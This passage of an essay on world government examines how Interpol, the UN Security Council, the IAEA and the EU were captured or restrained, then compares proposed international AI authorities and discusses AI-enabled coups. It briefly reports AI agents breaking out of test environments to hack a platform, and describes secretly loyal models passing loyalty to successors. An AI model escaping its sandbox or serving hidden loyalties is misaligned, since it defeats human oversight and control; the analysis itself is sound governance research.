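Subsidiarity still had some effect, since officials had to give reasons for acting at the European level and probably dropped some bad ideas as a result. But the actual limit on the Union was the power its members had kept. Countries that disliked the European prosecutor stayed out of the scheme. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2020 that the European Central Bank had not properly justified its bond purchases, and the bank supplied documents to satisfy the German authorities, though it did not accept that the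 court had jurisdiction over it. Subsidiarity worked best where the lower body could refuse, as Niebuhr would have predicted.

Subsidiarity is weakest for the tasks that might justify a world authority. If one reckless project anywhere could endanger everybody, no state can protect its citizens by acting alone, so the task passes to the world level. The principle then allows the authority but gives little guidance on how to restrain it. It could still limit the authority to that task and leave the regulation of schools, hospitals and ordinary software to national governments. But many computers used for harmless work can also do dangerous work, so an authority could always find reasons to inspect them.

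Consent has a different weakness, because nations give it only once, at the start. John XXIII required agreement to set the authority up and left open what should happen if a nation later changed its mind. The generation that signed would bind people not yet born. A small country might also sign because staying out would be too risky, and its consent would then mean much less than consent freely given. Regular votes to renew the authority's powers would help, though each vote would also give a powerful state a chance to wreck the system by threatening to leave.

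If both safeguards fail, Catholic teaching relies on conscience. John XXIII wrote in the same letter that people are not bound in conscience to obey laws contrary to the moral order, and Paul VI allowed in 1967 that revolution might be justified against a clear and long-standing tyranny. Neither pope explained how people could resist a world authority that held all the decisive weapons, and Niebuhr had no plan for that case either.

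The Catholic Church is a possible check on a world authority that Niebuhr's account of rival states leaves out. It has members in nearly every country and would not disappear if the states lost their independence. Its record against modern tyranny is mixed. The Vatican signed a treaty with Hitler's government in 1933. In the summer of 1941, Bishop Clemens von Galen of Münster preached openly against the killing of disabled patients, and people passed copies of his sermons around Germany. That August Hitler halted the central program, which had killed about 70,000 people, but doctors went on murdering patients less openly. Hitler put off punishing Galen because he did not want to lose the support of German Catholics during the war, and a world ruler with no foreign enemy to fight would have less reason to wait.

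## Capture and restraint in existing international bodies

No international body has held all the decisive weapons, so nobody can test the warning about tyranny directly. But four existing bodies hold real powers, and governments have tried to use each of them for their own purposes. Interpol circulates requests for arrest, the UN Security Council can order sanctions and authorize war, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the European Union makes law for twenty-seven countries.

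### How governments use Interpol against exiles

Interpol cannot arrest anyone. It links the police of 196 countries through national liaison bureaus, which ask one another for help. Charlie Magri, a lawyer who spent six years at Interpol, now challenges its notices for clients. His 2026 article with Ted Bromund in EJIL: Talk!, *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch*, describes the three channels bureaus use. A red notice asks police everywhere to find a person and hold him for possible extradition, and headquarters staff check it before publishing it. A diffusion can make a similar request, but a bureau sends it directly to other countries, so any review comes after they have received it. Bureaus can also message each other, including to request an arrest. Interpol counted 27,525 notices of all kinds and 30,015 diffusions in 2025, compared with tens of millions of messages a year.

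Interpol's constitution strictly forbids it to do anything political. Governments get around the ban by accusing their critics of ordinary crimes or terrorism. *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026) gives the account of Idris Hasan, a Uyghur who had left China in 2012. Moroccan police detained him at Casablanca airport in July 2021 on a red notice that China had requested. Interpol withdrew the notice the next month, but he spent 43 months in jail. China says it follows Interpol's rules.

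In January 2026 the BBC and the French investigative outlet Disclose published findings from thousands of leaked Interpol files. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes* reports that about 86,000 red notices were in circulation and that the public could see fewer than a tenth of them. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* lists Russia (4,817), Peru (4,457) and Tajikistan (3,493) as the countries with the most red notices in September 2024. These totals don't measure abuse, since a country may simply be chasing many fugitives. Interpol's own review commission examined 194 files linked to Russia in 2024 and found that close to half failed its standards, which is better evidence. That share probably overstates the general rate, because people complain about the worst files.

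No government controls Interpol as a whole, but any member can use its reach against a particular enemy. Niebuhr's examples, which involve a single conquering nation or party, do not cover this kind of capture. Some governments have also sought influence over Interpol's leadership. *Weaponizing Interpol*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, reports that the United Arab Emirates gave the organization $54 million in 2017, roughly as much as all other members paid in dues. Four years later, the members elected an Emirati general as president over the protests of human rights groups. China exerted a cruder influence over an earlier president, Meng Hongwei, who was also a Chinese vice-minister. He disappeared on a visit home in 2018, and Interpol accepted his resignation while China held him.

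### Interpol's reforms and the ways around them

Interpol set up a task force in 2016 to check red notices and diffusions. In 2024 it identified 2,462 files that broke the rules, which suggests that the checks work and that governments keep trying to evade them. The review commission can issue binding orders to delete files, and at least 322 complainants had their files removed in 2024. Demand has outgrown the commission. Estlund Law's *Lyon, France* reports that it considered five requests from individuals in 1986 and received 2,586 admissible ones in 2024. MENA Rights Group's *INTERPOL’s role in facilitating transnational repression in the MENA region* relays the complaint that targets have no right to a hearing, to examine the evidence against them or to appeal.

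Governments also turned to Interpol channels with fewer checks. Belarus, already under closer supervision by Interpol, reported opposition figure Veronika Tsepkalo's car as stolen, and police arrested her at the border between Albania and Greece in August 2024. Interpol took nearly two months after the misuse came to light to remove 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from its stolen-vehicle database. Disclose reports that Russia has used Interpol's messaging system to look for dissidents.

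Interpol's members then made the messages harder to supervise. Under rule changes made in 2024 and 2025, headquarters and the review commission may read a message they were not copied on only if they have permission or learn of a possible violation. A government whose red notice Interpol has refused can therefore send the same request by message the next day. Magri and Bromund add that the target will ordinarily never know. Both have a professional stake in the matter, and police have good reasons to keep investigations confidential. But without permission to read a message, reviewers depend on someone else to notice a possible violation, and the people best placed to notice are the police who sent or received it.

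In 2026 INTERPOL's General Assembly voted unanimously to add a Silver Notice for tracing criminal assets (INTERPOL, 2026). Ben Keith, a lawyer who specializes in these cases, told Tatlow that the new notice will help trace stolen money but is easier to get than a red notice and harder to remove. Banks may freeze an exile's accounts long before anyone reviews the request.

Interpol can punish members that misuse its systems, but it won't say which ones it has punished. It argues that secrecy encourages the country concerned to cooperate and avoids politicizing the process. This argument has some force, because Interpol also needs those members' police to catch murderers. But secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether Interpol treats its members evenly. According to an internal memo of January 2025, a larger share of Turkey's files broke the rules than of most countries', yet Turkey faced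 no such measures. Disclose reports that Interpol recently lifted the measures it had placed on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

The most reliable protection has come from outside Interpol. A red notice is only a request, so a country with independent courts or a cautious ministry can decline to act on it. Japan obtained one in 2012 against Paul Watson, an anti-whaling activist. He spent five months in custody in Greenland in 2024 before Denmark refused to extradite him, and Interpol did not delete the notice until 2025.

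### The Security Council and its veto

The Security Council can bind every UN member, and it works much as Niebuhr expected a core of great powers to work. The veto, which was also at issue in the dispute over the Baruch Plan, prevents a majority from turning the Council against any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). It also prevents any one of the five from using the Council for its own ends over the others' objections.

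On September 17, 2026, the UN Security Council voted on a US proposal to renew a panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on Iran. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (Lederer, 2026) reports that eleven of the fifteen members voted for it and that Russia and China blocked it. Western envoys accused the two of shielding Tehran, while the speaker of Iran's parliament praised them for rejecting political abuse of the Council (Press TV, 2026, *Russia, China veto rejects ‘political abuse’ of UNSC*). Both descriptions of the veto may be accurate, since the United States was at war with Iran when it proposed the panel, and Iran was refusing inspectors access to important nuclear sites.

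UN sanctions on Iran are back in force because of a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal. Its drafters knew that Russia or China might veto new sanctions, so they arranged for the old ones to return if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A single veto could block that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in September 2025. Russia denies that the sanctions are valid, though, and the Council now has no panel to report who ignores them.

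The worst effect of the UN Security Council veto is to protect its holders and their allies when they are in the wrong. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. The United States has repeatedly vetoed demands for a ceasefire in Gaza. The veto also does not restrain a great power that acts without the Council's approval, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

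After the Ukraine veto, the General Assembly decided to meet within ten working days of every veto to debate it. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) quotes the Assembly's president as saying that this "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council. Small states can hear a great power's reasons in public, which is far less than the constitutional rights Niebuhr hoped they would have. They also cannot abolish the veto, which has been entrenched for eighty years because any change to the UN Charter needs the consent of all five permanent members.

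When the Security Council's five permanent members agree, people without a veto can suffer. In October 2001 a Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda. Governments froze his assets, but nobody showed him the evidence, and he had no judge to appeal to. He sued in the European Union, and its Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that the EU could not enforce the listing without respecting his right to defend himself. The Council did not control that court, and European governments could no longer be sure of carrying out the Council's orders. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to examine such complaints, and it took Kadi off the list in 2012.

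### Inspectors without an army

The IAEA, which several proposals for AI bodies take as a model, is much weaker than Baruch's Authority would have been, and it has no force of its own. Under its statute, inspectors have access "at all times to all places and data" they need to account for the nuclear material a country has agreed to put under safeguards. If they find a violation, they report it to the director general, who passes it to a Board of Governors made up of member states. The board can cut off the agency's assistance and must report the violation to the Security Council, where permanent members have a veto. Members may also leave the agency, as North Korea did in 1994, before testing a bomb in 2006.

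A government that wanted to capture the International Atomic Energy Agency could do so through its board, the appointment of its director general or the intelligence that states supply to it. The agency's statute forbids staff to take instructions from outside, but it guarantees board seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. The rules are also unequal, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons.

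The IAEA's independence faced its hardest test before the invasion of Iraq. Several governments had given the agency documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Its inspectors compared the letters' form and signatures with real correspondence from Niger's government and concluded that the letters were fake. Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general, told the Security Council this on March 7, 2003, in a report titled *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. The report covered 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. A CIA memo dated four days later, *Iraq’s Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger*, did not dispute his finding about the documents. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and their own search afterwards found no revived nuclear weapons program.

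The Bush administration then tried to deny ElBaradei a third term. Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei Set to Win Third Term* cites a press report that the administration had intercepted dozens of his calls with Iranian diplomats. The administration asked fifteen countries for help, including Britain, Canada and Australia, and all refused. "Everyone turned us down, even the Brits," an American policymaker complained, according to Arms Control Wonk's *ElBaradei to get Third Term*. US officials next offered to drop their objections if he got tougher on Iran, and in June 2005 the board reappointed him. He kept his job because the United States, though the most powerful member, had only one vote and its closest allies would not side with it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the pressure changed anything he later did.

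Iran now makes the opposite accusation, that Western powers control the agency. On June 12, 2025, the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing the nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation and has kept inspectors away from the damaged sites since. On September 9, 2026, the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia, China and Iran complained in a joint statement that the decision risked politicizing a technical matter.

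The complaint is a weak description of the inspectors' finding. The inspectors reported that they could not verify the state of certain sites and materials, and Iran agrees that it has not let them in, though it says the attacks have made safe access impossible. The complaint is more persuasive about the board, because the United States had bombed the sites and then helped to sponsor the resolution, which made it both a party to the dispute and one of the judges. The referral has had little effect so far, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls it largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

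Other inspectors have been less independent. The UN commission that looked for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s borrowed staff and equipment from national governments. In 1999 American officials told reporters that US spies had worked under cover on its teams, as Iraq had been saying for years. Inspectors who depend on a great power for skills can give its spies access even if they take no orders from it.

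### The European Union's courts and elections

The European Union has more power to make law than the other three bodies and more ways to correct itself. Its executive, the European Commission, proposes and enforces laws. National ministers and a directly elected Parliament must normally both agree before a proposal passes, and anyone with a case before a national court can challenge the resulting law.

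In 1999 the European Parliament forced all twenty members of the European Commission to resign. Paul van Buitenen, an auditor, had given members of Parliament documents on fraud, and the Commission suspended him and cut his pay. Parliament made the Commission accept an inquiry by independent experts, who found that one commissioner had hired her own dentist as an adviser and that hardly anyone would accept responsibility. The commissioners resigned within hours of the report. They had behaved much as Michels would have predicted of officials under criticism, but Parliament had the power to dismiss them.

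Judges have also overruled EU lawmakers. A 2006 EU law required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for at least six months. An Irish rights group challenged it, and the Court of Justice struck it down in 2014 as a disproportionate intrusion on privacy. The law had been in force for years by then, and some governments kept national versions of it afterwards.

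The Union has had more trouble restraining its strongest members. Euro countries had promised to keep their deficits below 3 percent of national income, largely because Germany insisted. When Germany and France both broke the limit, EU finance ministers voted in November 2003 to suspend proceedings against them. The Commission sued, and the Court annulled the ministers' decision. But neither country paid a fine, and in 2005 the governments loosened the rules.

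A national government can also undermine the Union. The Union relies on national judges to apply European law, so a ruling party that controls its own country's courts weakens that law for everybody. Poland's government, for example, gave a new chamber the power to punish judges. Suspending Poland's vote required the other members to agree unanimously, and Hungary promised to block it. In 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended the chamber, and the Commission deducted the money from Poland's European funds. Polish voters removed the government's majority in 2023. The fines put pressure on the government, but the election did more to correct the problem, and the Union could not guarantee that the election would be fair.

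The right to leave protects a country only if it can bear the consequences of leaving. Britain could, but Greece's government in 2015 thought Greece could not.

### Conditions that went with abuse or restraint

Governments have used Interpol against innocent people, even though it has a narrow task and no force of its own. National police supplied the force, often without asking whether the request was honest. The International Atomic Energy Agency also has a narrow task and no police, but governments have had much less success in using it against innocent parties. This is most likely because its inspectors gather evidence themselves and publish their reasoning, so other experts can check it. Interpol mostly passes on accusations from governments and keeps them secret. An AI authority that acted on its members' reports of hidden projects would have the same weakness, even if its staff were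 honest.

Abuse was easiest where a request took little effort to make and did harm before any review. A review body that can annul a decision is much less useful to someone already in jail. Remedies were also slow everywhere. Kadi waited eleven years to get off the UN's list and Watson thirteen to get off Interpol's, and Europe's court took eight years to end a law that affected hundreds of millions of people.

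Powerful states mostly used these bodies to exempt themselves. The five permanent members of the Security Council did so through the veto, the nuclear powers through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and France and Germany by escaping the EU's deficit rules. That supports Niebuhr's view of great powers. But he also expected rights for small nations to make an international order more just. Small states can be as ruthless toward their exiles as large ones, and equal membership in Interpol gave Tajikistan's dictatorship the same reach as any democracy.

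Four bodies are too few to prove any of this, and they are not a fair sample. Governments accepted these bodies partly because they were too weak to threaten them, and none has held preponderant power. In most of these cases the correction came from outside the body's control, such as from the Danish ministry that released Watson, the European court that sided with Kadi or the governments that refused to help remove ElBaradei, so an authority that could overrule all of them might behave differently.

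Interpol's early history comes closest to a complete capture. Police chiefs founded its predecessor in Vienna in 1923. When Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the Nazis took over the office and its files. Reinhard Heydrich, the head of Germany's security police, became president in 1940 and moved the headquarters to Berlin. The other members had no way to remove him, and no rival organization formed. Armies outside the body's control defeated Germany, and police officials from the surviving countries rebuilt the body at a conference in Brussels in 1946.

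## Proposed international bodies for advanced AI and their powers

No international AI authority exists yet, but several people have drafted plans detailed enough to show who would run one. The proposed bodies range from an agency that could only inspect data centers to a laboratory with the sole right to build the most advanced systems.

### Why people want an AI authority

The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely. They think no country can remove the danger by stopping alone. They estimate that an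 American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years before somebody else did. The federalists of the 1940s reasoned similarly about the atomic bomb.

Other proposals focus more on who would control such a system. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) aims to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence, because such control could lead to a world dictatorship. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), Chesterman and Hall want an international agency because they think AI's direction is too important to leave to a handful of companies or a few powerful states. Both proposals are meant partly to prevent tyranny, which Niebuhr's readers fear from an international body itself.

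Governments asked for much less in 2026. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

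Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the two countries agreed that month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold talks in November. Scher and colleagues had listed such hotlines, which have no power over anyone, among the early steps toward the agreement they propose.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres went somewhat further at a summit in Barbados on November 23. He urged states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about accidents and near misses. At the same summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Her position would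 be hard to reconcile with a worldwide cap on training, and even harder to reconcile with a single laboratory.

### An agency that inspects

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for an "IAEA for AI" at a 2026 summit in New Delhi (Kalak, 2026, *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*). In 2023 he and two colleagues had described an authority that could inspect advanced systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their products. The IAEA has no such power to restrict, so Altman was asking for a stronger body than the name implies. In May 2026 OpenAI backed a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

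Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, likes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for an AI agency because chips should be easier to track than nuclear material. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he notes that nine countries have nuclear weapons, while a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most advanced AI chips and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines for printing them. He thinks the AI agency would need expert staff from many countries and a reputation as a neutral arbiter. He adds that the IAEA largely has these qualities, but that Iran was still bombed.

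Inspectors would have more trouble finding out what the chips were doing. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the atomic agency's tools for use on AI. The agency relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. A camera or seal can show that nobody has moved a rack of chips, but the rack looks the same whether it is running an existing model for customers or training a new one.

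Scher and colleagues describe some ways around this. Training currently requires much more traffic between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could insist on cables that are too slow for training but fast enough to run finished models. Operators could also declare each job, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check that the results match. They doubt that anyone can yet monitor chips securely from a distance, so inspectors would at first have to work inside the data centers, where armies and intelligence services would not welcome them.

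If an international AI agency copied the IAEA's rules, a board of member states would appoint its head with the approval of a conference of all members. Each state on the board would have one vote. Companies and governments would keep their own computers and models, and any country could leave.

### A treaty that caps training

Scher and colleagues propose a body that could prohibit training runs as well as inspect them. Their draft would ban any run that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations, known as floating-point operations or FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its R1 model. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show inspectors the code and data and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. A Brazilian university, for example, might need American and Chinese approval to train a medium-sized model, though the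 body's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as medicine.

The limits on chips follow from the limits on training. Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so people could keep small clusters but couldn't do much forbidden training on them.

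That holds only if training methods stop improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and 16 H100s could train it in three days without permission. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or much more efficient to train, including teaching and publishing it. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organizations, and the staff could track where researchers work. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. They say that research bans are normally a bad idea and that they would prefer to do without one.

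An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern all this. The two would have to agree on every decision, and each could veto anything the technical staff proposed. They would appoint the director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall him. In an emergency he could change the training limits on his own, but only for thirty days. The Council could amend the agreement without the consent of other members, which could only make suggestions and attend a conference every three years. The Council could expand, but the draft doesn't require it to.

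The staff would have to give the United States and China all the information it collected. Either country could also block a surprise inspection of its own sites, because the Council would have to approve each such inspection unanimously. The Security Council's five permanent members have a similar privilege.

The draft's enforcement provisions are harsh. The Council could require a violator to give up its AI hardware. Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could act on its own by sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data center, even in a country that had never joined. Such action would have to be a last resort, proportionate and publicly explained, and could not serve as a pretext for conquest or a change of government. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the action afterward. Since the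 Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. For the Netherlands or South Korea, that would mean giving up a major industry. After a country left, other members could still attack its data centers if they had evidence that it was building superintelligence.

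An earlier version gave smaller countries much more say. It appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two leaders of the same institute. Under Article III of that version, each member would have one vote on policy at a yearly conference. A council of fifteen would consist of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states. None would have a veto, so a majority could order an inspection of the United States or China. The later draft defends the two-member council on the grounds that the United States and China lead in AI and that a small group can change the rules faster. Those two countries would probably find this council easier to accept, but everyone else would have less protection from them. Scher and colleagues published a conference version in July 2026 and again acknowledged that the political will for an agreement did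 not exist.

### One laboratory for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one international laboratory the sole right to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match or outperform people at most intellectual work. Member states would control the sale of AI chips and order cloud companies to block any other training run above a limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. The plan resembles Baruch's Authority for atomic energy.

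One proposal was based on the concern that an AI system might become dangerous during training, so inspecting it after it was built would be too late. It called for a laboratory without competitors, which could go slowly. The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best at the time, try to make them provably safe, and stop if it failed. According to Lawfare, the investor Ian Hogarth, who led Britain's AI safety institute, also proposed a joint laboratory in a highly secure facility, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, for the last years of work on AGI.

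MAGIC would also be very secretive. Its computers would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate groups, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison for revealing secrets. The proposal called for vetting research even before sharing it with scientists from member countries, since a method for making small models safer might also make large ones stronger. Members would share the benefits, such as new medicines, but most would know little about what the laboratory could do.

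The paper suggests Singapore as a possible host because it is stable and on good terms with both the United States and China. The proposal has no rules for choosing the laboratory's director, weighting votes or letting a member leave. *Taking control* (2023), a later policy paper that adopts the plan, promises "democratic oversight" of the most dangerous systems, but the original proposal contains nothing that would provide it. The proposal is only a sketch of a few pages, but these omissions concern the questions that matter most for a body with so much power.

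### A project led by a coalition

In 2026, Forethought, a research organization, offered a more specific plan for building AGI jointly. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. It models the project on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to own a worldwide network of communications satellites. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought prefers this precedent to CERN or the Manhattan Project because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. Forethought describes the 2026 plan as unfinished and almost certainly wrong in its details.

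Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would need permission to use more than 10²⁷ FLOP to train a model outside the project, a thousand times the limit Scher and colleagues would set. Other countries that observed the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that exceeded it would lose all trade in AI. China could join, but not as a founder.

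Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 percent. Countries in good standing would share 10 percent, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent to other countries and to companies. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make or block them alone. Forethought accepts this dominance because it doubts that the United States would join on other terms.

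Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes. The main text also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this second condition. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all 23 percent and the votes attached to those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 remaining votes, just over two-thirds. Under the appendix's rule, it could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

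Forethought also wants physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut them down. The founders would also divide up the model weights, which are the numbers that store what a model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. If the technology allows, each founder would hold an encrypted part, and at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock the whole.

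The plan has no rules for appointing the project's head or for members' withdrawal. It does require the founders to replace the first arrangements with permanent ones within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. Intelsat made a similar change. The United States began with about 61 percent of the votes, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40 percent. But Intelsat's other members could bargain for that change partly because the United States still needed them, even with satellites. If AGI could do nearly all useful work, the United States' partners might have much less to bargain with by the time the talks began.

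### How the designs compare

The table uses the IAEA's own rules for the inspection agency. "No rule" means that the proposal leaves the matter open.

| Question | Inspection agency | Scher and colleagues' agreement | MAGIC | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What may it see? | Sites that states place under inspection | Large chip clusters, training code and data, some researchers' work | Training runs and chip sales, through member governments | Its own project and large training runs by members |
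| What may it forbid? | Nothing | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Advanced training by anyone else | Members' training above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission |
| What may it seize? | Nothing | Council may make violators give up hardware, and members may seize or destroy it | No rule | No rule, but it may cut off trade in AI |
| What may it build? | No AI models | Tools for monitoring chips | Advanced AI | AGI and superintelligence |
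| Who appoints its head? | The board, with the members' approval | The United States and China | No rule | No rule |
| How do members vote? | One vote for each state on the board | The United States and China must agree | No rule | By investment, with 52 percent for the United States |
| Who hosts the computers? | Their present owners | Their owners, at monitored sites | A neutral country, perhaps Singapore | The United States has half, other founders have half |
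| Who holds the weights? | Developers | Developers, but the staff may demand copies | Presumably the laboratory | Each founder holds an encrypted part |
| Who can leave? | Any member | Any member that gives up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment | No rule | No rule |

### Inspecting, licensing and building

An agency that only inspects can harm a country by accusing it falsely or leaking its secrets. But it depends on governments to act on what it reports, and governments with their own AI experts can check its findings. It also loses most of its power when a country expels the inspectors.

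A body that licenses the development of more advanced AI can hold back a rival of its strongest members, and an applicant it refuses has nowhere else to apply. It could therefore preserve the lead of those already ahead, even without gaining new abilities of its own. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let companies keep running powerful models they had trained before the agreement, while preventing latecomers from training models to match them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly unequal, since it recognizes five states as nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons.

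A monopoly developer would have abilities that no member could match. Its members might not be able to check its claims about safety, because only its own staff would have worked with such systems. Its power could also outlast the agreement that created it. Inspectors keep only their notes if their treaty collapses, but whoever has the weights and enough computers after a joint AGI project collapses still has AGI.

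Control of the weights and computers matters at least as much as votes. The encrypted parts in Forethought's proposal would protect a stored model better than a running one, because the project has to decrypt the weights to use them. While the model was running on American soil, the other founders would depend mainly on their shutdown switches, and on the United States not having disabled them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and detailed plans for responding to theft of the weights or an internal power grab. Both would help only if the people carrying out the plans were not the ones grabbing power.

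The three kinds of power tend to come together. A monopoly developer needs inspectors to check that nobody else is building AI and governments to punish anyone who does. A licensing body could also lead to a developer later. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for eventually lifting their proposed ban, including the creation of a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI.

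## Whether the warning applies to those who would control an AI authority

The ministers, engineers and career officials running an AI authority would face the same temptations that Niebuhr saw in the victors of 1945. Advanced AI does not change human nature, so his premise about office holders is as strong as before. But these officials would have more to gain from abusing their power. Leaders in the Swiss experiments took advantage of their followers more often when they had an extra, more lucrative option, and a system that could do the work of a whole ministry would give an official many such options.

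Niebuhr's premise about groups also applies here, with one difference. A government that needs its citizens' sacrifices has to claim a universal cause, and critics can hold it to what it says, as the signatories of Charter 77 did. A government whose machines did most of its fighting and working would need fewer sacrifices, so it might not bother pretending to serve such a cause.

AI weakens the premise about preponderant power in some ways and strengthens it in others. An authority that wanted to stop large training runs today would mainly have to watch a few chip factories and the largest data centers, which would take less force than disarming every army. But if training keeps getting cheaper, the authority will eventually have to watch many people with small clusters. A joint laboratory raises a different problem, because the system it builds might itself be the preponderant power.

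### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Niebuhr believed that unbalanced power leads to injustice. Even the worst tyrants have faced some restraint, because they needed other people to carry out their orders. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused an order to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. He went to prison, and other commanders carried out the massacre that June. Two years later an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within three days. A ruler cannot know in advance how many people will refuse an order, so he has to keep a large number of people loyal or afraid.

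Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could free rulers from this dependence. In an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson explained that someone who seizes power today needs soldiers to use force, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, any of whom can obstruct him. If AI systems could do those jobs, a ruler would need only the few people who controlled the systems.

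They worried about several kinds of plot. A head of state could have military AI systems built to obey him instead of the law. A developer could train a model to be secretly loyal to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to later models it helped build, so that systems in many government departments served him. Or a few people inside a leading project could keep its best model for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while everybody else had much weaker models.

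Some of this depends on machines that do not exist yet. Armies still need people to supply and repair their weapons, and the factories that make AI chips need skilled staff in several countries, who could refuse to work for a usurper. A plot that used AI for planning and hacking would need fewer helpers than one that used robot soldiers, so it could come sooner.

The danger also depends on the kind of authority. An inspection agency would have no machines that could replace an army, whereas a joint laboratory would have the best AI systems in the world and perhaps a few hundred people who understood them.

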